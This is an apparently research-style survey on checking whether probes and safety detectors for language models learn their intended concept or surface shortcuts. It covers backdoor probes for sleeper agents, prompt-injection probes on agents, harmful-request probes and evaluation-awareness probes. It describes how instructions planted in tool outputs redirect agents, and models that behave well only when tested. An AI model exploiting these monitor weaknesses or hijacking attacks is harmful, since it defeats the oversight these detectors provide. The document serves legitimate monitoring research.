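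Later work seems to justify this caution. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that backdoored models show distinctive patterns in their attention and output probabilities when a trigger is present. A detector could pick up these patterns whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tried it on six newer models with a range of backdoors. For each model, its average AUROC fell between 0.40 and 0.67. One backdoor works in the opposite direction, since its trigger is a password that restores normal behaviour, so a good probe for misbehaviour should score below 0.5 on it. But leaving it out raises the lowest average, for a Llama model, only to 0.45.

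Mahmoud and colleagues did better, with averages of 0.60 to 0.81, using a small set of internal features they had found in one backdoored model. Similar features recur across backdoors that cause harmful answers, needless refusals, wrong sentiment labels and password locks. The researchers interpret them as a "behavioral-mode switch" and not as a sign of misalignment. Such a switch is a broader concept than deception, and a detector of it would transfer across many sleeper agents. It would not catch all of them, because a backdoor that tied the year 2027 to answers about Israel hardly activated the shared features.

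None of this proves that the original probe detected an artefact, because the newer models differ from Anthropic's in architecture and training, which can matter a great deal. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication on two Llama models in which even whether further training removed a backdoor depended on the optimiser, the base model and how the backdoor was inserted. A probe's success on one set of sleeper agents is therefore limited evidence about another set, and even weaker evidence about models without an inserted backdoor.

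### What a person would say

When people supply the labels, a detector could always have learned what a person would say instead of the intended content. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. To do this well, it has to predict what will really happen, including whether a thief will tamper with the camera. The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

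Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state and reports it. A "human simulator" uses only the predicted footage to work out what a person watching it would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases. If people mislabel a few examples, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

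Transfer tests have the same weakness. Footage of other vaults, valuables and thieves would not distinguish the two reporters as long as people label it by watching. The developers would need cases where they know the truth by other means, such as footage from a camera they tampered with themselves. Reward models are an obvious place to look for this rival, since an annotator may have missed an error or been impressed by a response's length.

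### Calculating a rival's score

Once a rival is on the list, a developer can calculate how well it would do on a test set. Suppose that a yes/no feature is present in a share a of the positive examples and a share b of the negative ones, and that a detector gives a score of 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. The positive one scores higher with probability a(1 − b). The two tie with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. Therefore

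AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + (a − b)/2.

If 97% of the lies in a test set come after an instruction to lie, and 5% of the honest answers do, a detector of the instruction scores 0.5 + (0.97 − 0.05)/2 = 0.96. In HANS, every example has full word overlap whatever the right answer is, so both proportions are 1 and the overlap rule scores 0.5.

A developer can estimate a and b before running the detector, perhaps by reading only a hundred or so examples. If an AUROC of 0.90 counts as a pass, any yes/no feature with a − b of at least 0.8 would also pass. For a graded feature such as length, the developer can compute the AUROC directly, using the feature itself as the score.

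### How far a pass should change the odds

Bayes' theorem shows how much a pass favours the concept over a rival:

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass if the detector uses the concept) / P(pass if it uses the rival).

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and a detector would pass an ordinary transfer test with probability 0.90 if it used the concept and 0.85 if it used the rival. On a conflict set, where the concept and the rival give opposite labels, those probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.02.

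| Evidence | Odds in favour of the concept | Probability that the detector uses the concept |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 0.90/0.85 = 1.06 | 51% |
| Ten independent ordinary passes | (0.90/0.85)¹⁰ = 1.77 | 64% |
| One pass on a conflict set | 0.90/0.02 = 45 | 98% |

It would take 67 independent ordinary passes to provide as much evidence as the single conflict set. Ordinary passes are seldom independent, because test sets made in the same way tend to contain the same rival features.

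Estimating the probabilities takes some judgement, but the AUROC formula limits how much. If a rival feature would score 0.96 on a test with a pass mark of 0.90, nobody can reasonably claim that a detector relying on that feature would probably have failed.

The 98% figure also depends on there being only two possible explanations. Suppose instead that the concept has three rivals and that all four start at 25%. The detector passes a conflict set for one rival, but a detector using either of the other two would have passed it with probability 0.85. The probability for the concept is then 0.90/(0.90 + 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.02) = 34%. A developer therefore needs a conflict set for every serious rival, or one in which several rivals differ from the concept at once. It also seems wise to reserve some probability for rivals nobody has thought of.

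### Detectors that use both features

So far the detector has used either the concept or the rival, but a linear probe can easily give weight to both. Let C be +1 when the concept applies and −1 when it does not, let S be +1 or −1 in the same way for the rival, and let

score = αC + βS,

where neither α nor β is negative. On data where C and S always agree, the score is (α + β)C. Only the sum of the weights affects it, so no amount of such data can show how much of the sum is α and how much is β.

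On a conflict set, S = −C and the score is (α − β)C. The detector ranks the examples correctly if α is greater than β and incorrectly if α is smaller. A pass shows that the concept has more weight than the rival, but the rival's weight may still be considerable. Matched pairs in which C changes and S stays the same are even easier to pass. The two scores differ by 2α, so the detector passes whenever α is positive, however large β is.

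To find β, a developer has to hold C fixed and vary S. Honest answers with the rival feature score 2β higher than honest answers without it, and if the difference pushes them over the threshold, they become false alarms. The next table gives the results for four detectors, assuming a threshold of 0 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each score.

| α | β | AUROC where C and S agree | AUROC on a conflict set | Matched pairs ranked correctly | False positive rate without the rival feature | False positive rate with it |
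|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 99.8% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.71 | 96% | 2% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.13 | 80% | 2% | 79% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 50% | 2% | 98% |

A transfer test that keeps C and S together cannot distinguish between these detectors. The detector with α = 0.3 ranks 80% of matched pairs correctly, which could seem respectable, although it relies mostly on the rival feature. The detector with α = 0.6 does better than chance on every ranking test, but if the rival feature were medical vocabulary, a hospital using it would get false alarms on a third of its honest answers.

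### Why the training data may not decide between them

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural problem like the surgical ink, which may carry information from the doctor's examination that is missing from the rest of the picture. If it does, the most accurate classifier on the training data has to use the ink. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that uses only the right features would do as well as the others, but nothing in the data favours it, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which predictor the developer gets.

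Their simplest example has the same form as the mixed detector. Early in an epidemic, the growth in infections depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the average duration of an infection. Early case counts determine this difference but not the two rates separately. Many pairs of rates fit the counts equally well, yet the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

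The problem also arises with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in a large health database but varied much more in accuracy for non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135, so a developer who picked the best score on British data would have learned little about how well it would transfer.

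McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found even greater variation from repeated training alone. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, and its accuracy there always fell between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS examples that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Test results for one detector may therefore not hold for the next one from the same procedure. Retraining a detector several times to check this takes little compute. For a probe fitted by logistic regression, the seed usually makes little difference, but a developer can vary the training examples or the layer instead. Inputs on which the retrained versions disagree are a good place to look for rivals not yet on the list.

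### When many environments are enough

If one new dataset can't rule out several rival features, a large variety of datasets might. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass varies, but the link between cows and their shape does not. The method therefore looks for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment, meaning every source or situation that supplies data. Transfer is a weaker requirement, since one classifier only has to do well in every environment.

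A numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows that a rule can transfer with low error even when the relation it relies on is not quite stable. The quantity to predict, Y, equals a cause X plus random noise, and an effect Z equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. X and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X is 1 in both environments, while the best multiplier for Z is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. That difference would barely show in a transfer test, because the rule for Z from the first environment has a mean squared error of about 1 in the second, compared with 20 for the rule for X. Yet if something later changed Z without changing Y, the errors of the rule for Z could grow without limit.

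In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated how many environments invariant risk minimization needs. In their model, stable features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while varying features relate to it differently in each. With linear predictors and unlimited data, the method isolates the stable features if there are more environments than varying features. With fewer environments, the best solution by the method's own criterion also uses varying features. A predictor that uses only varying features can even have a lower error than the correct predictor, which uses only stable ones.

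For example, suppose two rival features, length and formality, could explain a detector's transfer, and both are equally noisy. In one environment, positive examples exceed negative ones by 2 units of length and 1 of formality, and in another by 1 unit of length and 2 of formality. Each feature's link with the label varies, but their sum is 3 units higher for positive examples in both environments, so a detector that adds them looks invariant. A third environment, where each feature differs by 1 unit, shows that it isn't, because the sum is only 2 units higher. No other weighting of length and formality gives the same difference in all three environments.

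The weight of a pass depends on how many environments differ in the link between the rival features and the label. If the rival is the prompt template, twenty topics that share one template count as a single environment.

For non-linear detectors, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on almost all training inputs but also uses the varying ones on inputs far from the training environments. With many varying features, distinguishing this predictor from the correct one would take an enormous sample. In a distant environment where the varying features have the opposite relation to the label, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The construction proves that such predictors exist and that the method may select them over the correct one. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them,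 but their existence is reason enough to repeat conflict tests in the setting where a detector will be used. A lie detector that passes a conflict test on short trivia answers may still rely on the rival feature in long transcripts of an AI agent's work.

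## Checking safety filters against simple baselines and matched inputs

When a rival feature is as simple as the presence of an instruction to lie, a developer can work out by hand how well it would score on a test set. Surface information such as length, position and wording can combine in too many ways for that, so the developer can instead train a very simple second predictor on this information alone, using the detector's training examples and labels, and run both on the same new data. If the simple predictor transfers about as well, the detector's transfer is no evidence that it has learned anything deeper. The check takes little compute because the simple predictor doesn't need the monitored model.

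### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a declared set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the best score that any predictor can reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and only within it can a probe show that a model has computed something beyond the simple inputs. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

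normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg mostly probes for quantities and not for yes/no labels, so the scores are values of R², the share of the variation in a target that the predictions account for. If T is the target and O the simple inputs, the floor is

1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where Var(T) is the variance of the target and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. Replacing O with the full input gives the ceiling.

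One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The target is a gene's effective precision, which depends partly on the depth of sequencing in each cell and partly on how much the gene's activity varies between cells. The data state the depth, but the model has to infer the variation. In one dataset, depth alone gives an R² of 0.60, the full input gives 0.97, and a probe on scGPT's activations gives 0.81. The normalised score is therefore

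(0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57.

On a second dataset the probe scores only 0.57, but the floor is 0.13 and the ceiling is again 0.97, so the normalised score is 0.52. Although the raw scores are very different, the probe covers about half the gap between floor and ceiling on both datasets.

The same formula works with accuracy or AUROC, though the ceiling is rarely known for a safety detector. For published probes of language models, Garg usually sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive normalised score. If the simple predictor misses some surface cues, however, the floor is too low and the probe looks better than it should. Garg therefore recommends choosing the simple predictor's inputs before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several increasingly rich baselines when no single choice is obviously right.

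The ratio becomes unreliable when the baseline is already close to perfect accuracy. Garg re-examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of characters in the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. For education, the probe was about one percentage point below this baseline, but its normalised score was −0.24. That exaggerates a small difference, so comparing the raw scores is more sensible here. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the text was full of clues. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its users.

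When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the attribute. Always guessing the most common answer would have given 0.25 to 0.50, so much of the surface cue transferred. We would therefore have to compare a probe's score on the second model's conversations with the text classifier's accuracy on them, rather than with chance.

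### Scores that fall because the data carry less information

New data can change the floor and the ceiling, so a raw score may fall even if the model represents the target as well as before. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each simulated study i reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ². The studies' true effects also vary, with a variance τ² that the model isn't given. The right weight for each study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the model has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

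The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. Garg wrote the simulation and could therefore calculate the exact floor from the sampling variances alone, and the exact ceiling from the variances and the estimates together. In the new data, sampling noise was larger and accounted for most of the variation between estimates. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Normalised score |
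|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| New | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The probe's raw score fell by more than a third and the model's prediction error rose twelvefold, but these changes don't show that the representation broke down. The maximum achievable score also fell, because noisier estimates contain less information about τ², and the probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before.

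Headroom can also shrink because the target depends less on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor towards the ceiling. This happened only slightly here. Where the effect is larger, a probe's raw score can stay high on new data even if the model infers nothing, and a developer could easily mistake that for successful transfer.

Garg's result is about what information the activations contain, and it doesn't show that the model performed well on the new data. On that data, the model's error was about twice that of an ideal estimator that knows τ², while on familiar data it was 3% higher. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the model has to estimate τ², but Garg doesn't calculate how much.

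### A shortcut that transfers: probes for planted instructions

AI agents read emails, web pages and files written by other people. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such text so that the agent follows them instead of its user's request. A linear probe on the agent's activations can act as a first filter and send suspicious text to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested such probes on six open-weight models. They used AgentDojo, which simulates four applications: banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel booking.

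The standard training data come only from runs that contain an attack. A moment is labeled positive if the agent has just read tool output containing injected text, and the other moments in those runs are labeled negative. Probes trained this way had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 even in applications not in their training data.

Kale and Vishwanath then trained a logistic regression on seven numbers that contain no information about the content of the text or the state of the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. This baseline reached 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones.

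The shortcut transfers because the injections in AgentDojo appear at predictable moments and usually lengthen the text, whatever the application. Training on banking and Slack and testing on travel and office work changes the tools, data and tasks but preserves both regularities. The probes' scores of 0.97 to 0.99 in new applications look like strong evidence when compared with chance, but they are only a few points above the floor set by the shortcut.

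Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found the same problem a few months earlier in one agent that reads web pages as text and as screenshots. For instructions planted in text, a baseline using four numbers about step and length had an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score is somewhat artificial because one of the four numbers was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. No deployed monitor would have that number. Still, if it is enough to pass a test, passing that test doesn't show that a probe responds to what the planted text means.

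For attacks displayed as a banner on the screenshot, the four-number baseline had an AUROC of only 0.614, while the probe reached 0.998. Li and colleagues then replaced the banner's text with gibberish in the same position, font and colour. The probe still separated these banners from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998, but it scored 0.489, about chance, when ranking malicious banners against scrambled ones. It probably beat the baseline by using a visual feature that the baseline did not include. The probe may still have some sensitivity to meaning, since there were only 20 banners of each kind and it ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718. A shorter account of the study, *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, says that the controls "do not prove content blindness".

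### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

A high floor shows that a detector could pass a test without the intended concept, but not that it did. To check whether it did, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with inputs that match it in most respects. A clean twin is the same point in the same task without the injection, and in most pairs the two prompts are otherwise identical. A look-alike puts a harmless notice inside the attack's formatting. They also tested harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, and plain-text attacks, which keep the attacker's request but drop the formatting.

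Against clean twins, the seven-number baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, because position no longer differs within a pair and only length still helps. The standard probes ranked attacks above clean twins better, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they must respond to something in the injection. But at the default probability threshold of 0.5, they flagged 80% of the twins.

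These two results are compatible if the probe, like the mixed detectors described earlier, gives weight to both the injection and the moment it arrives. Training on the standard data doesn't penalize this, because all the negatives come from other moments in attacked runs.

Kale and Vishwanath's remedy was to add matched negatives, which are negative training examples that share with the positives whatever the detector should ignore. For attacks in one common format, they added the clean twin and a look-alike. They also added the other moments of clean runs, and included plain-text attacks as positives so that formatting alone would not predict the label. They changed the classifier from the standard recipe to a regularised logistic regression, so they also trained the new classifier on the standard data. The table gives medians over the six models, with the shares flagged at the default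 threshold.

| Applications | Training | AUROC, attack against twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Familiar | New classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Familiar | New classifier, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
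| New | Standard probe | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| New | New classifier, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New | New classifier, matched negatives | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In familiar applications, most of the improvement comes from the matched negatives and some comes from the change of classifier. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, and the repaired probe would send 74,000.

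Each kind of negative mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for. Adding only clean twins cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes left 12% of look-alikes and 37% of twins flagged. Adding an equal number of clean moments from other positions reduced the share of twins flagged only to 45%, so the benefit did not come simply from having more negatives.

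The repair only partly carried over to formats that the added negatives didn't cover. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, which had appeared in the probe's training data only in real attacks. In familiar applications, the repaired probe flagged 49% of these notices, compared with 11% in the format that the added negatives covered.

In new applications, the repaired probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe caught 95%. The AUROC against twins hardly changed, which suggests that much of the drop in false alarms came from lower scores overall rather than better separation. The result also depends heavily on the model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of twins, the repaired probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B but 31% on Qwen3.5-9B.

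A stricter threshold can hide the shortcut. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of a new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the repaired probe caught 74%. They explain that such a threshold is higher than the scores of most clean twins but lower than those of most successful attacks. The standard probe, though less selective, was the better monitor under those conditions, so a developer who only makes claims about performance there might reasonably prefer it.

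### A second floor for the repaired probe

The seven numbers leave out wording, so Kale and Vishwanath also trained a text classifier on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. Trained with the matched negatives, it ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.99 in both familiar and new applications. The repaired probe scored 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.92 in new ones, so its success against clean twins gives no evidence that it uses anything beyond wording. Wording is enough for this test because a clean twin lacks both the attack's formatting and its request, and either difference is enough to tell the two apart.

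Plain-text attacks leave more room to improve on the text classifier. In new applications, the probe ranked these attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the text classifier. If the ceiling is 1, the probe closed about a third of the remaining gap, since (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.32. This is the best sign in the study, though a modest one, that the probe responds to an attacker's request itself.

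With a threshold chosen on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, while the text classifier caught only 38%. The classifier ranked inputs well, but its scores had shifted too far for the old threshold to work.

### Harmful requests and harmless rewrites

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined probes meant to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations. They trained each probe on last-token activations from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections.

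Wang and colleagues compared these probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how much more common each word or short phrase is in one class than in the other. Most of these classifiers were more than 95% accurate, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the probes may rely on similar surface patterns. The high accuracy does show that the probes had little room to outperform the baseline on the original test, but two classifiers can both be 99% accurate for different reasons. They also ran the baseline only on data like the training data, so the results don't show how far the word patterns would transfer.

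Wang and colleagues next tested the probes directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewrites, which changed the form but kept the content harmless. The table shows the results for three models on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

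| Requests | Content | Form | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | Harmful | Typical of AdvBench | Nearly all |
| Rewrites | Harmless | Typical of AdvBench | 74–79% |
| Paraphrased rewrites | Harmless | Changed | 0.2–17% |

The difference between the last two rows is strong evidence that the probes respond to the form of a request, though a paraphrase by GPT-4o may change other things too. Content seems to have some effect as well, since the probes flagged fewer rewrites than originals. Measuring that effect properly would require harmful requests in the changed form, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

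The probes flagged 40 to 80% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Together with the results on the rewrites, this is enough to reject the claim that these probes respond selectively to harmfulness.

### What a failed threshold can hide

Wang and colleagues go further and call superficial pattern-learning "inherent to the probing paradigm". Part of their evidence is that the probes transferred very badly. When trained on ordinary requests and one of two harmful collections, the probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the requests in other harmful collections.

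These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, and a fixed threshold can fail even when the ranking survives. Suppose a detector flags a share t of the harmful requests and a share f of the harmless ones. Its AUROC can then lie anywhere between

t(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − t).

One probe, on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, flagged none of the harmful requests in a collection called HarmBench and 10.2% of the ordinary requests in one called Dolly. With t = 0 and f = 0.102, the AUROC could be anything from 0 to 0.90. The probe may have ranked the requests backwards, or it may have ranked them fairly well and needed a lower threshold. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, so we can't tell which happened.

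*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports both kinds of measure for similar probes on five models. Each probe used the difference between the average activations for harmful requests from AdvBench and those for ordinary instructions. Schwarz then tested the probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one asking for something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software during an authorised investigation.

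On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, from at least 0.996 on the original kind of data. Within pairs, the harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner 83 to 93% of the time. This rate is higher than the AUROC because topic also affects the scores, so a harmless request on a dangerous topic can outscore a harmful one on a milder topic even when it scores below its own partner. At the original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones.

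Choosing new thresholds on some of the pairs and testing them on the rest reduced the average of the two error rates, for missed harmful requests and blocked legitimate ones, from at least 34% to between 23 and 33%. The probes' scores therefore contained useful information about harm that the original thresholds had not captured, but the scores for harmful and legitimate requests overlapped too much for any single threshold to work well.

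When Schwarz trained new probes on labelled matched pairs, the probes recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained information that separated harmful from legitimate requests. The first probes had missed it because their training data contrasted harmful requests with everyday instructions, so a dangerous topic predicted the label almost as well as a harmful aim did. This is evidence that the fault isn't inherent in probing, but it doesn't prove that the new probes detect harmfulness itself. Language models wrote the pairs, and the two halves may still differ systematically in wording, so probes trained on matched pairs need to be compared with a text baseline trained on the same pairs.

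Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, and 96.5 to 100% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models can recognise harm but that the probes fail to use this understanding. They may well be right, but they report this test only for the original collections, where counting words also works well. The harmless rewrites would have been a better test, since a model that judged requests by their form would get most of them wrong.

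### What beating a floor proves

Some probes beat reasonable text baselines. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' criticism to probes that predict whether a safety classifier's decision agrees with the policy of the company using it. The researchers compared the probes with a logistic regression on short word sequences, and measured what share of the unsafe items missed by the classifier each method caught. The text baseline caught 7 to 56% and the probes 29 to 81%. The probe was at least 21.6 percentage points ahead in all six combinations of classifier and dataset.

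*Structured but Silent* (2026) makes the comparison on harder data, using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Its probes predict which capabilities a user's query requires. They were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for baselines using word sequences or sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning). Beating sentence embeddings is more impressive than beating word counts, because embeddings can capture similarities in meaning between sentences that share few words.

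Results like these show that a probe can get something from the activations that the baseline could not learn from the same training examples, but not that the activations contain information missing from the text. A model that reads only text computes its activations from that text, so a good enough baseline given the same text could always match the probe. How much the result shows therefore depends on how good the baseline is and what information it uses. For example, Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers omit wording and their text classifier omits position, so a probe might beat each one by using the information available to the other. A baseline that used both wording and position would be a stricter test.

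A probe that fails to beat a simple baseline may still have learned the intended concept. If a word-count baseline scores 0.98, even a probe that has learned the concept perfectly has little room to score higher on that test set. A fairer test needs new data in which surface cues predict the label less well, which matched clean inputs and harmless rewrites can provide.

Even a large margin over a good text baseline does not show which feature the detector uses. The probe in Li and colleagues' study beat its baseline by 0.384 and still could not reliably distinguish a malicious banner from gibberish. Many rival features are hard to capture with any simple baseline, because recognising them takes much of the model's own understanding. For instance, whether a conversation looks like a test or a piece of fiction may depend on subtle details spread over many paragraphs. To rule out such a rival,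 a developer needs a conflict set.

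## Testing where the concept and its rivals disagree: evaluation-awareness probes and lie detectors

The simplest way to build a conflict set is to cross the intended concept with one rival feature and collect inputs for all four combinations. The concept and the rival agree in two of the combinations, which are often the only two in the training data. They disagree in the other two, which form the conflict set.

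Developers worry about evaluation awareness because a model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently in ordinary use. The usual probe learns to separate the model's activations on benchmark questions from its activations on messages that people sent to a chatbot. The main rival explanation is that the probe has instead learned to recognise the distinctive layout of benchmark questions, such as a question followed by four lettered options.

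### One rival: test context and benchmark format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) independently varied the context (benchmark question or real request) and the format (benchmark or chat), then trained probes on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions in benchmark format and real requests in chat format, while a repaired probe was trained on all four combinations.

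| Context | Format | Source of the prompts | Flagged as tests by the standard probe | Flagged as tests by the repaired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real use | Chat | Users' first messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Test | Chat | First lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning | 0% | 100% |
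| Real use | Benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe flagged none of the conversational test items and 94.5% of the real requests in benchmark format. Devbunova reports only these shares, but the bounds given earlier limit the probe's AUROC to at most 1 − 0.945 = 0.055, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the result. The probe ranked the prompts in the conflict set almost entirely by format.

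Testing both kinds of conflict helps. If Devbunova had tested only the rewritten requests, one could have argued that any unfamiliar text raises the probe's scores. But the conversational test items were also unfamiliar, and none of them crossed the threshold.

A conflict set can introduce differences of its own, and Devbunova checked for several. Benchmark questions are longer than most chat messages, so she sampled real requests that matched them in length. The probe flagged almost none of the requests when they were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with their layout unchanged, so it was responding to layout rather than formality. The language model that produced the benchmark-style rewrites sometimes filled in an answer, which real benchmark questions don't contain. Before she removed these answers, the probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. Leaving the answers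 in would have made the probe's reliance on layout look weaker than it was.

### The rival that remains after the repair

Devbunova's test doesn't establish her conclusion that the repaired probe learned the underlying concept, because she scored the probe on a random fifth of the same data. Every test item came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every real request came from ShareGPT. A probe that had learned to recognise the datasets would have got the same results, since crossing context with format still leaves each dataset in only one context.

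The score of 100% on conversational test items makes this rival more plausible. Each item is only the opening line of a dialogue, and it is unclear what in such a line would indicate a test. Devbunova calls these items a proxy for conversational evaluation. They are also shorter than the other prompts, which gives the probe another possible cue.

She also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. These are test items from datasets that were new to both probes, and both classified all of them as real use. The result counts against the claim that the repaired probe recognises test items in general, but it is not conclusive, because the model might represent a blunt harmful request much as it represents a message from a real user. A better test would hold out whole datasets from each of the four combinations, so that the probe would classify both test items and real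 requests from new sources.

### Later results on evaluation awareness

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to open-weight models and had them classify which were tests. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. One Gemma model had reached 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508 on these prompts, because it classified most of the benchmark questions correctly but misclassified nearly all of the real requests in benchmark format. The repaired probe did much better than the models. Either the activations contain a distinction that the models can't report, or the probe was using something other than context.

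Nayan and colleagues favour the first explanation because of another experiment. They reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains test-like and deployment-like questions. One model's accuracy at telling the two kinds apart fell from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on activations from the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every set of reworded prompts. They conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answer without destroying the model's internal representation.

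The floor for this dataset is too high to support that conclusion. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counted words separated the same two classes of SAD prompt with an AUROC of 0.993. The test-like prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, in which words such as "choice" and "would" are common, while the others are real requests with words such as "write" and "message". Noël used the original prompts, so the floor for the reworded ones is unknown, but it would be easy to measure by running the same kind of classifier on them.

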